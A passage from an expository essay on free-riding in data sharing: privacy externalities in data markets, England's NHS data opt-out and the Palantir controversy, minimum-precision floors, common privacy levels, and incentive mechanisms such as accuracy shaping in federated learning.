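Ben cannot escape by refusing. If Ann sells and he does not, he still loses 2 × 0.405, which is the same 0.81. For any correlation ρ and privacy value v, the price that each accepts is

v(2 − ρ²)² / (2(4 − ρ²))

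Once the correlation exceeds about 0.85, the platform pays less for both people's data than it would for one person's.

At a price of 0.44, it would also be an equilibrium for neither to sell, because a lone seller would lose more than the payment. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the equilibrium it prefers. Without that assumption, the harm is smaller but doesn't disappear. The platform could pay Ann alone her full price of v/2 and learn 0.905 about the two of them, which is profitable when v is below 1.81. Any sale does more harm than good when v is above 1, so the platform could still profit from a harmful sale when v is between 1 and 1.81.

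The market works well if the people who value their privacy more than the platform values the information are unlike everyone else. If they resemble people who sell, the result is usually wasteful. One example has two communities of ten people, with a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same community. The first community values privacy at 0.9. If the second values it at 5, then by the paper's condition a correlation of about 0.08 between the communities is enough for a ban on the data trade to leave people better off in total. The example favours a ban because a sale by the first community yields a gain of only 0.1 per unit of information. If its members valued privacy at 0.5, the correlation between the communities would have to be more than twice as high.

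The model also gives reason to doubt that people lose little by contributing data. People who hand over data for a small discount may accept it only because others have already exposed them. It is hard to tell from prices alone whether this or indifference explains their choice.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, reach a similar result for a company that buys shoppers' data and resells what it learns. The company has to pay each shopper only for what their data add to what it can infer from everyone else's. As the number of shoppers grows, each shopper's data add less, so the company pays each one less.

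But in their model the company also tells shoppers what it has learned, and they may find out something about their own preferences. The externality can therefore lead to too little sharing as well as too much:

- Suppose shoppers have similar tastes and already know them well. Pooling their data teaches them almost nothing and tells the seller how much they will pay. Collecting the data is profitable and harmful.
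- Suppose their tastes are unrelated but they all make the same error in judging them. Pooled data reveal the shared error, and each shopper can correct for it. Collecting the data is helpful but unprofitable, so nobody does it.

The clinic's readings can also share an error. If the machine reads ten points too high for everyone, no single patient can tell, but pooling a hundred readings might reveal the error. A patient who keeps a reading out of that pool withholds something that helps the whole group.

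Removing names solves only part of the problem. Bergemann and colleagues find that when shoppers look alike beforehand, the company will keep them anonymous if identifying them would reduce the total gains from trade. Sellers then cannot set a price for each person, but they can still use the pooled data to set one for the whole market.

### Privacy as a public good

*Privacy as a Public Good* (Fairfield and Engel, 2015) argues that privacy is partly a public good when one person's disclosure exposes others. On this account, the free-rider is the person who shares data carelessly rather than the one who withholds it, because the sharer enjoys the convenience and leaves others to bear some of the exposure. A person who posts a genetic profile online, for example, reveals a good deal about a brother or sister who never took a test.

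Fairfield and Engel are hopeful because laboratory experiments on voluntary giving suggest that communication, framing and sanctions can help groups protect privacy without heavy government intervention. But a clinic could use the same methods to persuade patients to contribute their readings. A patient who sends in a reading adds to one public good, the accuracy of the average, but may reduce another, privacy. The experiments show how groups sustain cooperation, but they don't help decide which of the two goods should take priority.

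In reply, *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons* (Hirsch, 2016) compares users' trust to a fishery, which recovers from moderate exploitation but collapses under too much. Each digital company gains by extracting more value from personal data, but all of them suffer if users stop trusting the industry. This is a tragedy of the commons in Hardin's strict sense, and the companies are the ones overusing the shared resource, trust.

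### Where the two sides differ

Yakowitz and Acemoglu and colleagues have different kinds of pool in mind, and much of their disagreement comes from that.

| | Public research data | A data market |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains | Anyone who can use the findings | Mainly the platform |
| What similarity between people does | Lets a sample inform everyone | Exposes people who refused to sell |
| What the recipient does with the data | Studies groups | Predicts individuals, and may set prices for them |

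Who benefits from shared data matters more to whether withholding it is free-riding than to the total benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their results would still hold if some of the benefit went to users. But a person who gets nothing from a platform's predictions cannot free-ride on them, however valuable they are to the platform.

Similarity between people produces both the benefit and the harm of sharing data. A hundred readings are informative about the next patient only because patients resemble one another. As one remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues propose an intermediary that removes from each person's data whatever it reveals about others. This would suit a platform that sells services tailored to each user, but in a clinic it would remove the information that makes an average worth publishing.

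The clinic's patients have much less to fear from similarity if the law stops insurers from using the average against them. In *The Public Trust in Data*, Huq (2021) proposes borrowing from the public trust, an old legal device that already governs some commonly held property, and notes that cities in the United States, Canada and Europe have tried limited versions for data. A patient has a weaker excuse for refusing to contribute to a pool with binding limits of this kind than for refusing to sell to a platform without any.

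### Chilling effects

Collection can also change what people do before any data reach the pool. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities, such as reading about a disease or confiding in a doctor, because they expect to be recorded. The legal scholar Cohen (2013) argues that privacy shelters the play and experimentation from which innovation comes, so the loss extends beyond the individuals who feel watched. Cohen's argument is about culture and includes no measurement of the effect's size.

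At the clinic, a chilling effect would partly defeat the purpose of compulsory contribution. Suppose 30 of the hundred patients drink heavily, and ten of those will not let researchers know. If every record goes to research, the ten tell their doctor that they drink moderately. The data then show 20% heavy drinkers, and the ten miss out on treatment. If patients can opt out, the ten tell the doctor the truth and withdraw their records. The data then show 20 heavy drinkers among 90 patients, or 22%, which is still far below the true 30% but slightly closer, and all 30 can get treatment.

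### Opt-outs from English health data

England lets patients keep their confidential records out of research and planning through a national data opt-out. According to NHS England's *National data opt-out*, the service has run since 2018, and 3,619,104 people, or 5.40% of those registered with a GP practice, had opted out by November 2024. Where an opt-out applies, NHS Digital removes the person's entire record before releasing the data and tells researchers how many records it removed.

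Many of the refusals came over two months in 2021, when the health service announced a plan to collect records from GP practices and campaigners urged patients to object. Kelly's *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out* cites figures from *The Observer* of more than 107,000 opt-outs in May and nearly 1.3 million in June.

The incentive to free-ride is very unlikely to have grown twelvefold in a month, since research was as useful in June as in May and a single record contributed just as little to it. Distrust, which the campaign encouraged, is a better explanation. But the campaign also told people that they could opt out, so some of the 1.3 million may have been free-riders who had not known how to do so before.

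The bias from missing records equals the share missing multiplied by the difference between the missing people and the rest. If about 5.4% of patients opt out, and 15% of them have a condition compared with 10% of the remaining patients, the true rate is 10.27%, and few researchers would notice the difference. The relative error could be much larger for stigmatised conditions. If one person in 200 has such a condition and 30% of them opt out, with the same overall opt-out rate, the released data would show a rate of 0.37% instead of 0.5%, an underestimate of about a quarter.

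Nobody can measure the real bias from the released data, because the missing records are not there to compare. *NHS national data opt outs* (Tazare, 2024) uses group totals to describe how opt-outs vary by age, sex, region and deprivation, but has to rely on hypothetical examples to discuss what they mean for research. Patients can also register a separate opt-out with their GP, and nobody counts these centrally, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*.

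Campaigners and officials disagree about how much damage opt-outs do. medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) argues that if GP-level opt-outs had affected patients, researchers using the national pandemic dataset would have complained loudly, and that even NHS England maintains they had no effect there. But medConfidential campaigns for patient privacy, and researchers' silence is weak evidence against a bias they would struggle to see. HSJ's *NHS surveys exempted from 1.6m patients' data sharing opt-outs* reports, though, that the NHS exempted its patient experience surveys from opt-outs for fear that refusals would undermine improvements in care.

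Survey evidence on motives is mixed. In Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, 64% of people who reported opting out were confident that the NHS protects data well, compared with 52% of all respondents. Of the same group, 42% supported using patient data to improve digital tools, compared with 35% of all respondents. Among respondents comfortable with the use of their own data, 41% said they had opted out.

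People who approve of the research, trust the safeguards and still withhold their data look more like free-riders than the bus driver does. Understanding Patient Data interprets their choice as informed caution and a wish for control. But many of these respondents have probably not opted out. According to medConfidential, 20% of people believe they have, nearly four times the official rate. Women in the survey also reported fewer opt-outs than men, while official statistics show more opt-outs among women.

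A person with no vote on how an aggregator behaves can still leave. *Privacy as Knowledge Commons Governance* uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "voice" and "exit" for these two kinds of influence, and treats opting out as a way to push those in charge to take participants seriously. On this view, someone who leaves in protest may improve the rules for the other participants. The 2021 wave of opt-outs seems to have worked this way, since Kelly reports that NHS Digital planned to delay the GP scheme again.

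The 2026 protest, over the Federated Data Platform, has achieved less. The US company Palantir supplies this system for running health services under a £330 million contract. In July, NHS England admitted that its paperwork had failed to disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data*). The health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs that mistrust of the company was driving opt-outs, with about 60,000 more in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). That is far fewer than the 1.3 million in June 2021. By the end of September, 44,000 people had also filed formal legal objections to the platform (Stanciuc, 2026, *Palantir NHS data platform*).

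Opting out was the wrong way to protest against Palantir, because patients who did so took their records away from researchers while the platform kept them. In June the National Data Guardian, England's official watchdog for patient data, had explained that the opt-out covers uses such as research and planning but did not apply to the platform, which then only supported care. The National Data Guardian (2026) deleted that passage in July as outside the scope of the statement. In November the government confirmed that the company would stay until 2029, a decision that Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) called a missed opportunity to start ending its role in the health service.

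## Minimum standards for taking part

England's data opt-out lets patients release their whole record or none of it. In the estimation game, the clinic's patients can also release a reading with so much noise that it is worth very little, and at equilibrium all hundred do. The simplest remedy is for the clinic to set a minimum precision, or floor, which limits how much noise a patient may add. Patients can still refuse to contribute.

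A minimum standard needs no money. Chessa and Loiseau point out that medical surveys already work in much the same way, since participation is voluntary but participants must give a minimum amount of time and information.

### The highest floor that everyone accepts

Suppose the clinic sets a floor of L and the other 99 patients comply. A patient who also complies has a privacy cost of L² and gets an average with a variance of 1/(100L). A patient who refuses has no privacy cost and gets a variance of 1/(99L). Complying is at least as good as refusing if

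L² ≤ 1/(99L) − 1/(100L)

The right-hand side equals 1/(9,900L), so L³ can be at most 1/9,900, and the highest floor that everyone accepts is about 0.047. At that floor, a patient who drops out gains 0.0022 in privacy and loses the same amount in accuracy.

The floor is above the voluntary precision of 0.037, so patients give more than they would choose to. If the other 99 complied and one patient could choose freely, that patient would release at about 0.023, half the floor. Patients comply anyway because their only alternative is to release nothing, so they compare the whole cost of complying with the whole benefit. With squared costs, the average cost per unit of precision is only L, half the marginal cost of 2L.

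The minimum standard lowers the variance of the average from 0.271 to 0.215. This is an improvement of about 26% as Chessa and colleagues measure it, by dividing the old variance by the new one. Every patient is better off, with a total cost of 0.217 instead of 0.273. But the best outcome for the group has a variance of 0.058, so the standard achieves only about a quarter of the possible reduction.

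Other cost curves give similar gains. If the privacy cost grows as the k-th power of precision, the improvement in a large group is a factor of k^(1/(k+1)), however much people mind disclosure. The gain is 26% for squared costs, 32% for cubed costs and 23% for the tenth power. Chessa and colleagues found a maximum improvement of roughly 20 to 40% in their simulations.

The floor helps least where free-riding is worst. When privacy cost is proportional to precision, the average cost per unit of precision equals the marginal cost, so an all-or-nothing choice gains the clinic almost nothing (about 0.5% with a hundred patients). The improvement also doesn't grow with the number of patients. With a million patients and privacy cost proportional to the square of precision, the best floor gives a variance of 0.01, about 79 times the variance a planner could achieve.

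### Setting the floor too high

When the floor is above 0.047, full participation is no longer an equilibrium. *Enhancing voluntary contributions in a public goods economy*, the journal version of Chessa and Loiseau's paper, notes that the number of contributors then falls in steps as the floor rises, because each floor has a largest group that will accept it. Replacing 100 with the group size in the earlier condition gives the numbers for the clinic.

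| Floor | Patients who contribute | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.271 |
| Just under 0.047 | 100 | 0.215 |
| 0.05 | 89 | 0.225 |
| 0.075 | 49 | 0.272 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 0.313 |
| 0.171 (best for the group) | 14 | 0.418 |
| 1 (unaltered readings only) | 1 | 1 |

Setting the floor slightly too high reduces the clinic's accuracy only a little, because the patients who remain give better data. The average becomes worse than with no floor only when the floor reaches about 0.075, which drives out half the patients. But at 0.05, eleven patients already free-ride completely, and they do slightly better than the 89 who comply. All hundred patients are alike, so the theory doesn't determine which eleven free-ride. Even at the highest acceptable floor, one patient can drop out at no loss, so Chessa and Loiseau recommend setting the floor just below that level.

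The clinic could easily misjudge the limit, because it depends on how much patients mind disclosure, which nobody has measured. If patients mind it twice as much as the clinic thinks, a floor of just under 0.047 keeps only 70 of them. The variance is then 0.307, still better than the 0.342 those patients would produce without a floor.

Chessa and colleagues found that publishing a list of who has signed up before anyone releases data never makes the average more accurate, and can do harm if there is no minimum precision. In the voluntary game, a patient who secretly drops out loses 0.0027 in accuracy, which is more than the 0.0014 saved in privacy. If the others can see from the list that someone has left, they raise their own precision to compensate. The dropout then loses only 0.0009 and is better off leaving. With a minimum just under 0.047, the others are already giving more precision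 than they want to, so they do not make up for a missing patient.

### How people respond to a minimum

Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2016) found in *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* that a minimum contribution had an effect even when it was below what people already gave, contrary to theory. They ran the standard laboratory game with 144 people at a university in Beijing, in groups of four with 20 tokens each. Every player decided once without a minimum and once with a minimum of either 2 or 7 tokens.

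The low minimum barely changed the average contribution, which rose from 7.58 tokens to 7.69. Players who had been giving 2 or less raised their contributions to 4.5 on average, well above what the rule required, but those who had been giving more cut theirs from 10.8 to 9.1, which cancelled most of the gain. The high minimum raised the average from 8.44 to 10.92, and the generous players hardly cut back. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people read the minimum as a signal of how much is expected, so a low one can lead generous people to give less.

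Their minimum was compulsory, so nobody could respond by giving nothing. The clinic's patients could, and those most likely to do so are the ones whose contributions the minimum would raise most. Chessa and Loiseau planned a behavioural study of a minimum with an opt-out, and the journal version still lists it as future work. For now, the 26% is a calculation that assumes people compare their options exactly, at a point where complying and refusing are almost equally good.

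### One privacy level for a members-only average

Bassily and colleagues get much larger gains from a similar rule in their model, where only members receive the average. They compare three ways of running such a group:

- Fully decentralised: people decide whether to join and how much noise to add.
- Partly decentralised: a coordinator fixes one epsilon for all members, and people decide only whether to join.
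- Central: a planner picks the members and gives each one an epsilon, and nobody can refuse.

In an example group of 100 people, the natural variance is 1 and each person's privacy cost is 1 per unit of epsilon, regardless of group size. Members who choose for themselves pick an epsilon of 0.074, from ε³ = 4/100². The planner, who counts the benefit to everyone, chooses 0.342, from ε³ = 4/100.

| | Epsilon | Variance of the average | Total cost of each member |
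|---|---|---|---|
| Members choose their own noise | 0.074 | 3.69 | 3.77 |
| Coordinator sets one level | 0.342 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Nobody joins | none | 1 | 1 |

Members who choose their own noise would be better off leaving, but everyone prefers to stay when a coordinator imposes the planner's noise level. Economists call the coordinator's scheme individually rational because joining leaves nobody worse off than staying out.

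Here the coordinator matches the planner exactly, because everyone has the same privacy cost. When costs differ, the coordinator's total cost and the variance of its average are still within a constant factor of the planner's in large groups. Bassily and colleagues conclude that letting people leave does little harm.

A common noise level can also keep a large group together whenever the planner would want one. This includes ordinary local noise, where a large group would fall apart if its members chose their own noise levels.

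### Why the floor does so much less

Unlike under the clinic's floor, people who leave the coordinator's scheme lose the average, so the required level can be as high as the group needs. To separate the effects of these two differences, the table gives the variance of the average in each case for the clinic's game. It assumes that patients who cannot see the average rely on their own reading, which has a variance of 1.

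| | Patients choose their own noise | Clinic sets the best level that all will accept |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can see the average | 0.271 | 0.215 |
| Only contributors can see it | 0.271 | 0.058 |

Restricting access achieves nothing by itself, because a patient can get access by submitting a value buried in noise. The floor alone achieves a little, and the two together reach the best outcome for the group. A patient who refuses to meet the floor of 0.171 now has a total cost of 1 instead of 0.088, whereas with a public average the same refusal would have lowered that cost. The patients would accept any floor up to about 0.995, which is very nearly the true reading, so the clinic could set the floor far higher than is good for them.

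The price is that doctors elsewhere lose the average too, and a clinic that leaked it would be back at 0.215.

### Patients with very different privacy costs

When people differ, the most reluctant person determines the highest floor that everyone accepts. If the bus driver who drinks heavily minds disclosure a hundred times as much as the other 99 patients, that floor is about 0.0007. The others already give around fifty times that, so it changes nothing for them. A floor just under 0.047, which the driver refuses, gives the clinic a much lower variance, about 0.216. This is a counterexample to Chessa and colleagues' conjecture that the highest floor everyone accepts gives the greatest improvement.

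Losing one driver has little effect, but losing a whole group that minds disclosure more and has different readings can distort the average. In the earlier example, sixty healthy patients have readings around 40 and forty unwell patients have readings around 65, so the true average is 50. Suppose the unwell patients mind disclosure four times as much as the healthy ones.

| Floor | Unwell patients | Average the clinic can expect | Variance | Typical error, in points |
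|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Contribute at 0.012 | 43.6 | 0.306 | 12.8 |
| 0.021 | Contribute at 0.021 | 46.2 | 0.293 | 11.5 |
| 0.065 | All refuse | 40 | 0.256 | 14.2 |

Even without a floor, the average is too low because unwell patients send the noisiest values and the analyst gives noisier values less weight. A modest floor helps by making these patients' data more precise and giving it more weight. The high floor produces the lowest variance but the least accurate average, so an analyst who considered only variance, as in the model, would choose it. The forty refusals should warn the clinic of a problem, but it cannot tell from them which way the average has moved.

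A small group with a common privacy level has the same problem. In one of Bassily and colleagues' examples, four people have a privacy cost of 0.1 per unit of epsilon and a fifth has a cost of 0.4. Total cost is lowest at an epsilon of 1.71, but the fifth person's cost is then 1.02, so that person leaves. Lowering epsilon to 1.61 keeps all five and raises their total cost only from 3.05 to 3.06, whereas losing the fifth person would raise it to at least 3.29.

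The clinic's forty unwell patients are harder to keep. If their privacy cost is 4 per unit of epsilon and everyone else's is 1, no common level would persuade them to stay in a group of a hundred. With the same mix of people, the group would need about 220 members before any level suited them. At about 250 members, they would accept the level that is best for the group, because larger groups need less from each member.

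The constant factor that Bassily and colleagues prove therefore applies to large groups, and it depends on how much people differ. When privacy costs rise more slowly than the square root of the group's size, the total cost is less than the planner's cost times r^(2/3), where r is the ratio of the highest privacy cost to the lowest. If privacy costs differ fourfold, the total could be up to 2.5 times the planner's, though with the clinic's mix of patients it would be about 5% higher. If they differ a hundredfold, the limit is about 22 times the planner's cost, which is a weak guarantee.

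Setting different minimums for different people would help. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* tested this in a laboratory game where some players had more to give than others. It compared a uniform minimum, one proportional to each player's means, and a progressive one that required richer players to give a larger share. Contributions rose most under the progressive minimum. A consortium of hospitals could likewise require more from those with more patients, since size is easy to see. The clinic has no similar way to tell how much its patients mind disclosure.

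### Checking the noise

A floor is only useful if the clinic can tell whether patients meet it. The clinic can learn almost nothing about how much noise a patient added from a single blurred reading, and little about the group's noise from all hundred together. The released values would have a standard deviation of about 93 points if every patient met the floor of 0.047, and about 104 if they all went back to their voluntary precision. With a hundred values, chance alone moves the measured standard deviation by about 7%, so the clinic could easily mistake one situation for the other, and it could not identify which patients had fallen short.

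The motive to cheat is weak under the clinic's floor and strong under a common privacy level. A patient who secretly adds extra noise while the others meet the floor saves only about 0.0005. In the group of a hundred with a common epsilon of 0.342, a member who secretly used 0.074 would cut their total cost from 0.52 to 0.29. If everyone did so, the variance would return to 3.69 and the group would collapse. The common level works so well because it requires people to give much more than they would choose to, which is also why it needs much better enforcement.

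A scheme is incentive compatible if the behaviour its designer wants is also each participant's best choice. Both schemes have this property only when participants cannot exceed the permitted noise. Chessa and colleagues can reasonably assume that they cannot, because they consider data that a secure repository already holds. Each patient consents to a certain precision, and the repository's software adds the noise. If participants do not trust a repository and add the noise themselves, the scheme needs some other way to enforce the limit.

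Bassily and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. For example, a patient's device could prove that it drew noise from the agreed distribution and added it to the reading, while the clinic saw only the noisy result. The proof would not show that the reading was real, so a patient who typed in an invented number would still pass.

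## Results that improve with contribution

When a coordinator sets one noise level for a members-only average, people who meet that standard see the result and everyone else sees nothing. An aggregator that controls access can also give better versions of the result to people who contribute more. This is easy with a trained model, because the aggregator can make worse copies by training on part of the data or adding random errors to the finished model.

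Federated learning lets organisations train a model together while each keeps its raw data. Hospitals could use it, for example, to build a model that finds tumours in scans, without handing over patients' records. Ordinarily, a central server combines the hospitals' changes to the model and gives them all the same updated model, however little each one contributed.

### One participant does all the work

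Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, calculate how much data self-interested participants would then supply. They simplify the setting by assuming that every data point is equally useful and that participants send the points themselves to the server. Each participant pays a fixed cost c per point, which can stand for staff time or for the privacy risk of releasing it. A participant that contributes m points and receives a model trained on M points has a payoff of

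a(M) − c × m

where a(M) is the model's accuracy. For their examples they simplify a standard guarantee from learning theory:

a(M) = A − 2√(k/M)

A is the best accuracy that any amount of data could achieve, and k measures the difficulty of the task. Accuracy counts as zero where the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose a hundred hospitals want the tumour model and a doctor has to label every scan. Let A be 0.95, k be 10 and c be 0.00001. (If perfect accuracy were worth $1 million to a hospital, labelling a scan would cost $10.) A hospital working alone labels scans until one more would add less accuracy than it costs. It stops when √k/M^(3/2) equals c, so M = (k/c²)^(1/3), or about 4,640 scans. Its model has an accuracy of 0.857 and its payoff is 0.811.

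Now suppose the server gives every hospital the full model. Once the pool holds 4,640 scans, labelling another costs any hospital more than the scan is worth to it, whoever labelled the others. So the hospitals label 4,640 scans between them, and the model is no better than one hospital could train by itself. If one hospital can label scans for 10% less than the others, it labels 4,980 and the other 99 label none.

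Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for any accuracy curve with diminishing returns, total data at equilibrium equal what the participant with the lowest collection cost would have collected alone, and that participant collects all of it. The estimation game had the same outcome when privacy cost was proportional to precision. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that if a law made developers of self-driving cars share their driving data, each developer would cut its own collection until it was using about as much data as before.

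The hospitals could do much better. If each labelled 1,000 scans, the model would reach an accuracy of 0.93 and each hospital's payoff would be 0.92.

### Accuracy shaping

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is accuracy shaping, in which the accuracy of the model a participant receives depends on how much data it supplied. The server publishes the schedule before anyone collects data. For a hospital that labels m scans while the others label S between them, it works as follows:

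- Up to the stand-alone amount m\*, which is 4,640 here, the hospital gets a model trained only on its own scans, with accuracy a(m).
- Between m\* and a higher amount m_max, it gets accuracy a(m\*) + r(m − m\*), where r is very slightly more than the cost c.
- From m_max upwards, it gets the full model, with accuracy a(m + S).

The server cannot deliver more accuracy than the full dataset allows, so m_max is the point where the rising line reaches the full model's accuracy.

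A hospital would label its first 4,640 scans without any incentive. Beyond that, the accuracy gained from its own data alone would not justify the cost of labelling more, so the server uses other hospitals' data to add just enough accuracy to make each further scan worthwhile. The next table shows one hospital's options when the other 99 have each labelled about 13,400 scans.

| Scans labelled | Cost | Accuracy received | Payoff |
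|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.020 | 0.809 | 0.789 |
| 4,640 | 0.046 | 0.857 | 0.811 |
| 9,000 | 0.090 | 0.901 | 0.811 |
| 13,400 | 0.134 | 0.945 | 0.811 |
| 20,000 | 0.200 | 0.945 | 0.745 |

Because r is slightly more than c, the payoff rises slowly as the hospital's contribution grows from 4,640 to 13,400, so the hospital contributes 13,400. Under ordinary full sharing, a hospital that labelled nothing in this situation would still get a model with an accuracy of 0.945, for a payoff of 0.945.

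At equilibrium, all hundred hospitals label 13,400 scans and receive the full model. The threat of a degraded model is enough, so the server never has to hand one out. But the hospitals have to believe the threat. If one fell short, the server could still give it the full model without losing anything, and if hospitals thought the server might do this, their incentives would be the same as under ordinary full sharing. Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the server always does what it announced.

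Shaping also provably collects at least as much data as any other scheme that uses no payments and leaves no participant worse off than it would be alone. A hospital working alone gets 0.811 after subtracting labelling costs from accuracy, so even a model with the maximum accuracy of 0.95 leaves it only 0.139 to spend on labelling. That is enough for 13,900 scans, or three times the stand-alone amount. With a hundred hospitals, shaping gets 96% of the way to that limit.

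Shaping uses the whole gain from cooperation to get more labelling. Each hospital's payoff is the same as it would have been alone, so only the model's users benefit, such as patients whose tumours it finds. The hospitals would prefer ordinary full sharing, which produces a worse model but gives them an average payoff of 0.857.

The incentive is also weak, because a hospital that stops at 4,640 scans loses almost nothing. The server can fix this by setting r slightly above the cost. If r is 10% higher than the cost, each hospital still labels about 12,600 scans and is 0.008 better off than it would be alone.

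### Tasks too costly for any one participant

Some tasks are too expensive for anybody to attempt alone. With the best choice of M, the stand-alone payoff is A − 3(kc)^(1/3). This is positive only if c is below A³/(27k), which is about 0.0032 for the hospitals. Accuracy rises above zero only once M exceeds 4k/A², or 44 scans. (Karimireddy and colleagues print these limits as A³/(3k) and 4A²/k, which do not follow from their payoff formula. Their cost limit is nine times too high, and their minimum would be less than one scan.)

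Suppose that each data point requires following a patient for years, at a cost of 0.02. No hospital would collect data alone, and under full sharing the hundred hospitals still collect nothing. They would all be much better off if each collected about six points, since the shared model would have an accuracy of 0.70 and each hospital would have a payoff of 0.57.

Shaping does get a hundred hospitals to collect about 43 points each, and they reach an accuracy of 0.853. It could work with as few as seven hospitals, because the cost per point divided by the number of participants has to be below 0.0032, and 0.02/7 is about 0.0029. The hospitals again gain nothing, though, because the cost of collecting the 43 points exactly cancels the value of the accuracy.

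Nobody collecting data is also an equilibrium. If the others give nothing, the server has no extra accuracy to offer, so collecting data is as hopeless for a hospital as before. Karimireddy and colleagues call their equilibrium unique in the main theorem but concede this exception in a later remark. They think the group is unlikely to get stuck there, and suggest that the platform could commit to collecting some data itself. In this example 45 points would be enough. The server could then offer a little extra accuracy from the start, so every hospital would gain by contributing, and each contribution would increase the reward for the next.

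Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, rule out the empty pool by assuming that every participant uses at least some minimum amount of data. After each round of training, participants revise how much data they use, given what the others used in the previous round. On two standard image collections, the amounts stabilized and the model's accuracy remained competitive, without any payments. But the method only guides participants to an equilibrium of their own costs and benefits, which can include plenty of free-riding because everyone still receives the same model.

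### Costs that only the participant knows

The schedule depends on a participant's cost c, so a hospital with a low cost could claim a high one and get the same model for less work. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the case where each participant's cost is either low or high and the server knows only the probability of each.

Suppose half the hospitals pay 0.00001 per scan and the other half pay 0.00003. If the server had each hospital's true cost, it could require 6,480 scans from each high-cost hospital and 13,300 from each low-cost one, and give everyone a model with an accuracy of 0.944. But a low-cost hospital that pretended to be high-cost would get the same model for 6,480 scans, raising its payoff from 0.811 to 0.879.

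To keep low-cost hospitals from pretending to have high costs, the server has to make the high-cost option unattractive. It asks for only 3,080 scans and gives a model with an accuracy of 0.842 in return. A low-cost hospital then gains nothing by pretending, so it labels 13,200 scans and gets the full model. When costs are private, the server therefore gives half the hospitals a degraded model, although a copy of the better one would cost nothing.

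*FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) also addresses false cost reports, but it aims for each participant to contribute the amount of data it would have used alone. Its scheme penalises any participant that strays from that amount, given its reported cost. It adds a competition, funded by fees from the participants, in which a false report lowers a participant's expected reward. As a result, all participants contribute the intended amount and are better off than they would be alone.

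That is less than shaping collects, but it may be enough. A hundred hospitals with 4,640 scans each would have a model with an accuracy of 0.941, compared with 0.945 under shaping, with about a third of the labelling. The guarantee assumes that all participants draw on the same kind of data and know nothing about one another's costs. Hospitals in one region that pay doctors similar salaries would probably know something about one another's costs.

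### Buying a model elsewhere

All these calculations assume that a participant that leaves has only its own data. If it could buy a model elsewhere, the server's threat to exclude it would be weaker. Suppose a company sells a tumour model with an accuracy of 0.93 for a price of 0.05. A hospital can then get a payoff of 0.88 without labelling any scans, so it will reject any scheme that offers less. The most the server can ask for falls from 13,400 scans to about 6,200. Accuracy falls only from 0.945 to 0.942, because the lost scans added very little. If the price fell below 0.01, the hospital would do better by buying the model than under any equal division of the labelling, and the pool would lose its members.

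In *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) let the pool sell the model it trains. Each organisation can join the training, buy the finished model or do neither, and the buyers' money rewards those who trained it. An organisation with little data can therefore get the model legitimately without contributing. In tests on a hardware prototype, the scheme increased participants' combined benefit by up to 352% over existing schemes.

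### Participants whose data differ

Karimireddy and colleagues name their assumption that data is interchangeable as a significant limitation of their work. Hospitals, for example, treat different populations, and each mostly wants a model that works for its own patients. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) trained models on handwritten characters, keeping the size of the training set fixed and varying how much of it came from one of two participants. The model performed better for that participant when the set contained more of its data.

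Free-riding can then be far more wasteful. In an example adapted from theirs, two hospitals each want a model to recognise two kinds of tumour. At one hospital, 98% of cases are of kind X and 2% are of kind Y, and at the other it is the reverse. One labelled case of each kind is enough to train the model. If each hospital labels a single case, the pool contains both kinds 96% of the time. If one hospital labels nothing, the other has to label about 150 cases to be 95% sure of including the kind it rarely sees. Both arrangements are equilibria if each hospital's target is a 95% chance of having both kinds. In the second, the hospital labelling 150 cases would miss the target if it labelled fewer, and the other already meets it without labelling any.

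This case has a low-cost equilibrium, but Procaccia and colleagues prove that in other cases even the best equilibrium costs far more than cooperation would, by a factor that grows without limit as participants demand more accuracy. Sometimes an equilibrium exists only if participants randomize their choices. They propose a payment scheme in which a planner assigns how much each participant contributes and reimburses their costs.

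Adding participants can even make the model worse. For a simple linear model trained by K participants with D data points each, the error formula derived by Li and colleagues reduces to

v/(KD) + s(1 − 1/K)

Here v reflects the noise in the data, and s reflects how much the participants' data differ. Adding participants reduces the error from noise but adds error from their differences. Suppose v is 1,000 and s is 0.1. Participants with 1,000 points each have an error of 1 alone and 0.109 in a group of a hundred, so they gain from joining. With 100,000 points each, their error is 0.01 alone and 0.099 in the group. Joining makes their error about ten times as large, so no schedule based on the accuracy of the joint model can give them a reason to join.

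In this example, a mixed population would split at 10,000 points. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025), in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning*, find a similar pattern at equilibrium, where participants with data of similar quality join as a group and others train alone.

An aggregator that wants to reward contributions fairly must also work out what each one was worth, and it can no longer do this by counting data points. A common measure is the Shapley value, which is the average amount a participant adds to the result across every possible order of arrival. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026) prove in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* that payments based on this measure can leave a participant worse off than training alone, even when its data help the others. This doesn't happen when the contributions are all alike.

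The measure is also hard to calculate reliably. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) notes that estimates of the same participant's contribution vary considerably with the method the server uses to combine updates. Its technique brought the estimates more than a third closer to the true values in half of the test scenarios. A hospital whose reward depended on such an estimate would have good reason to dispute it.

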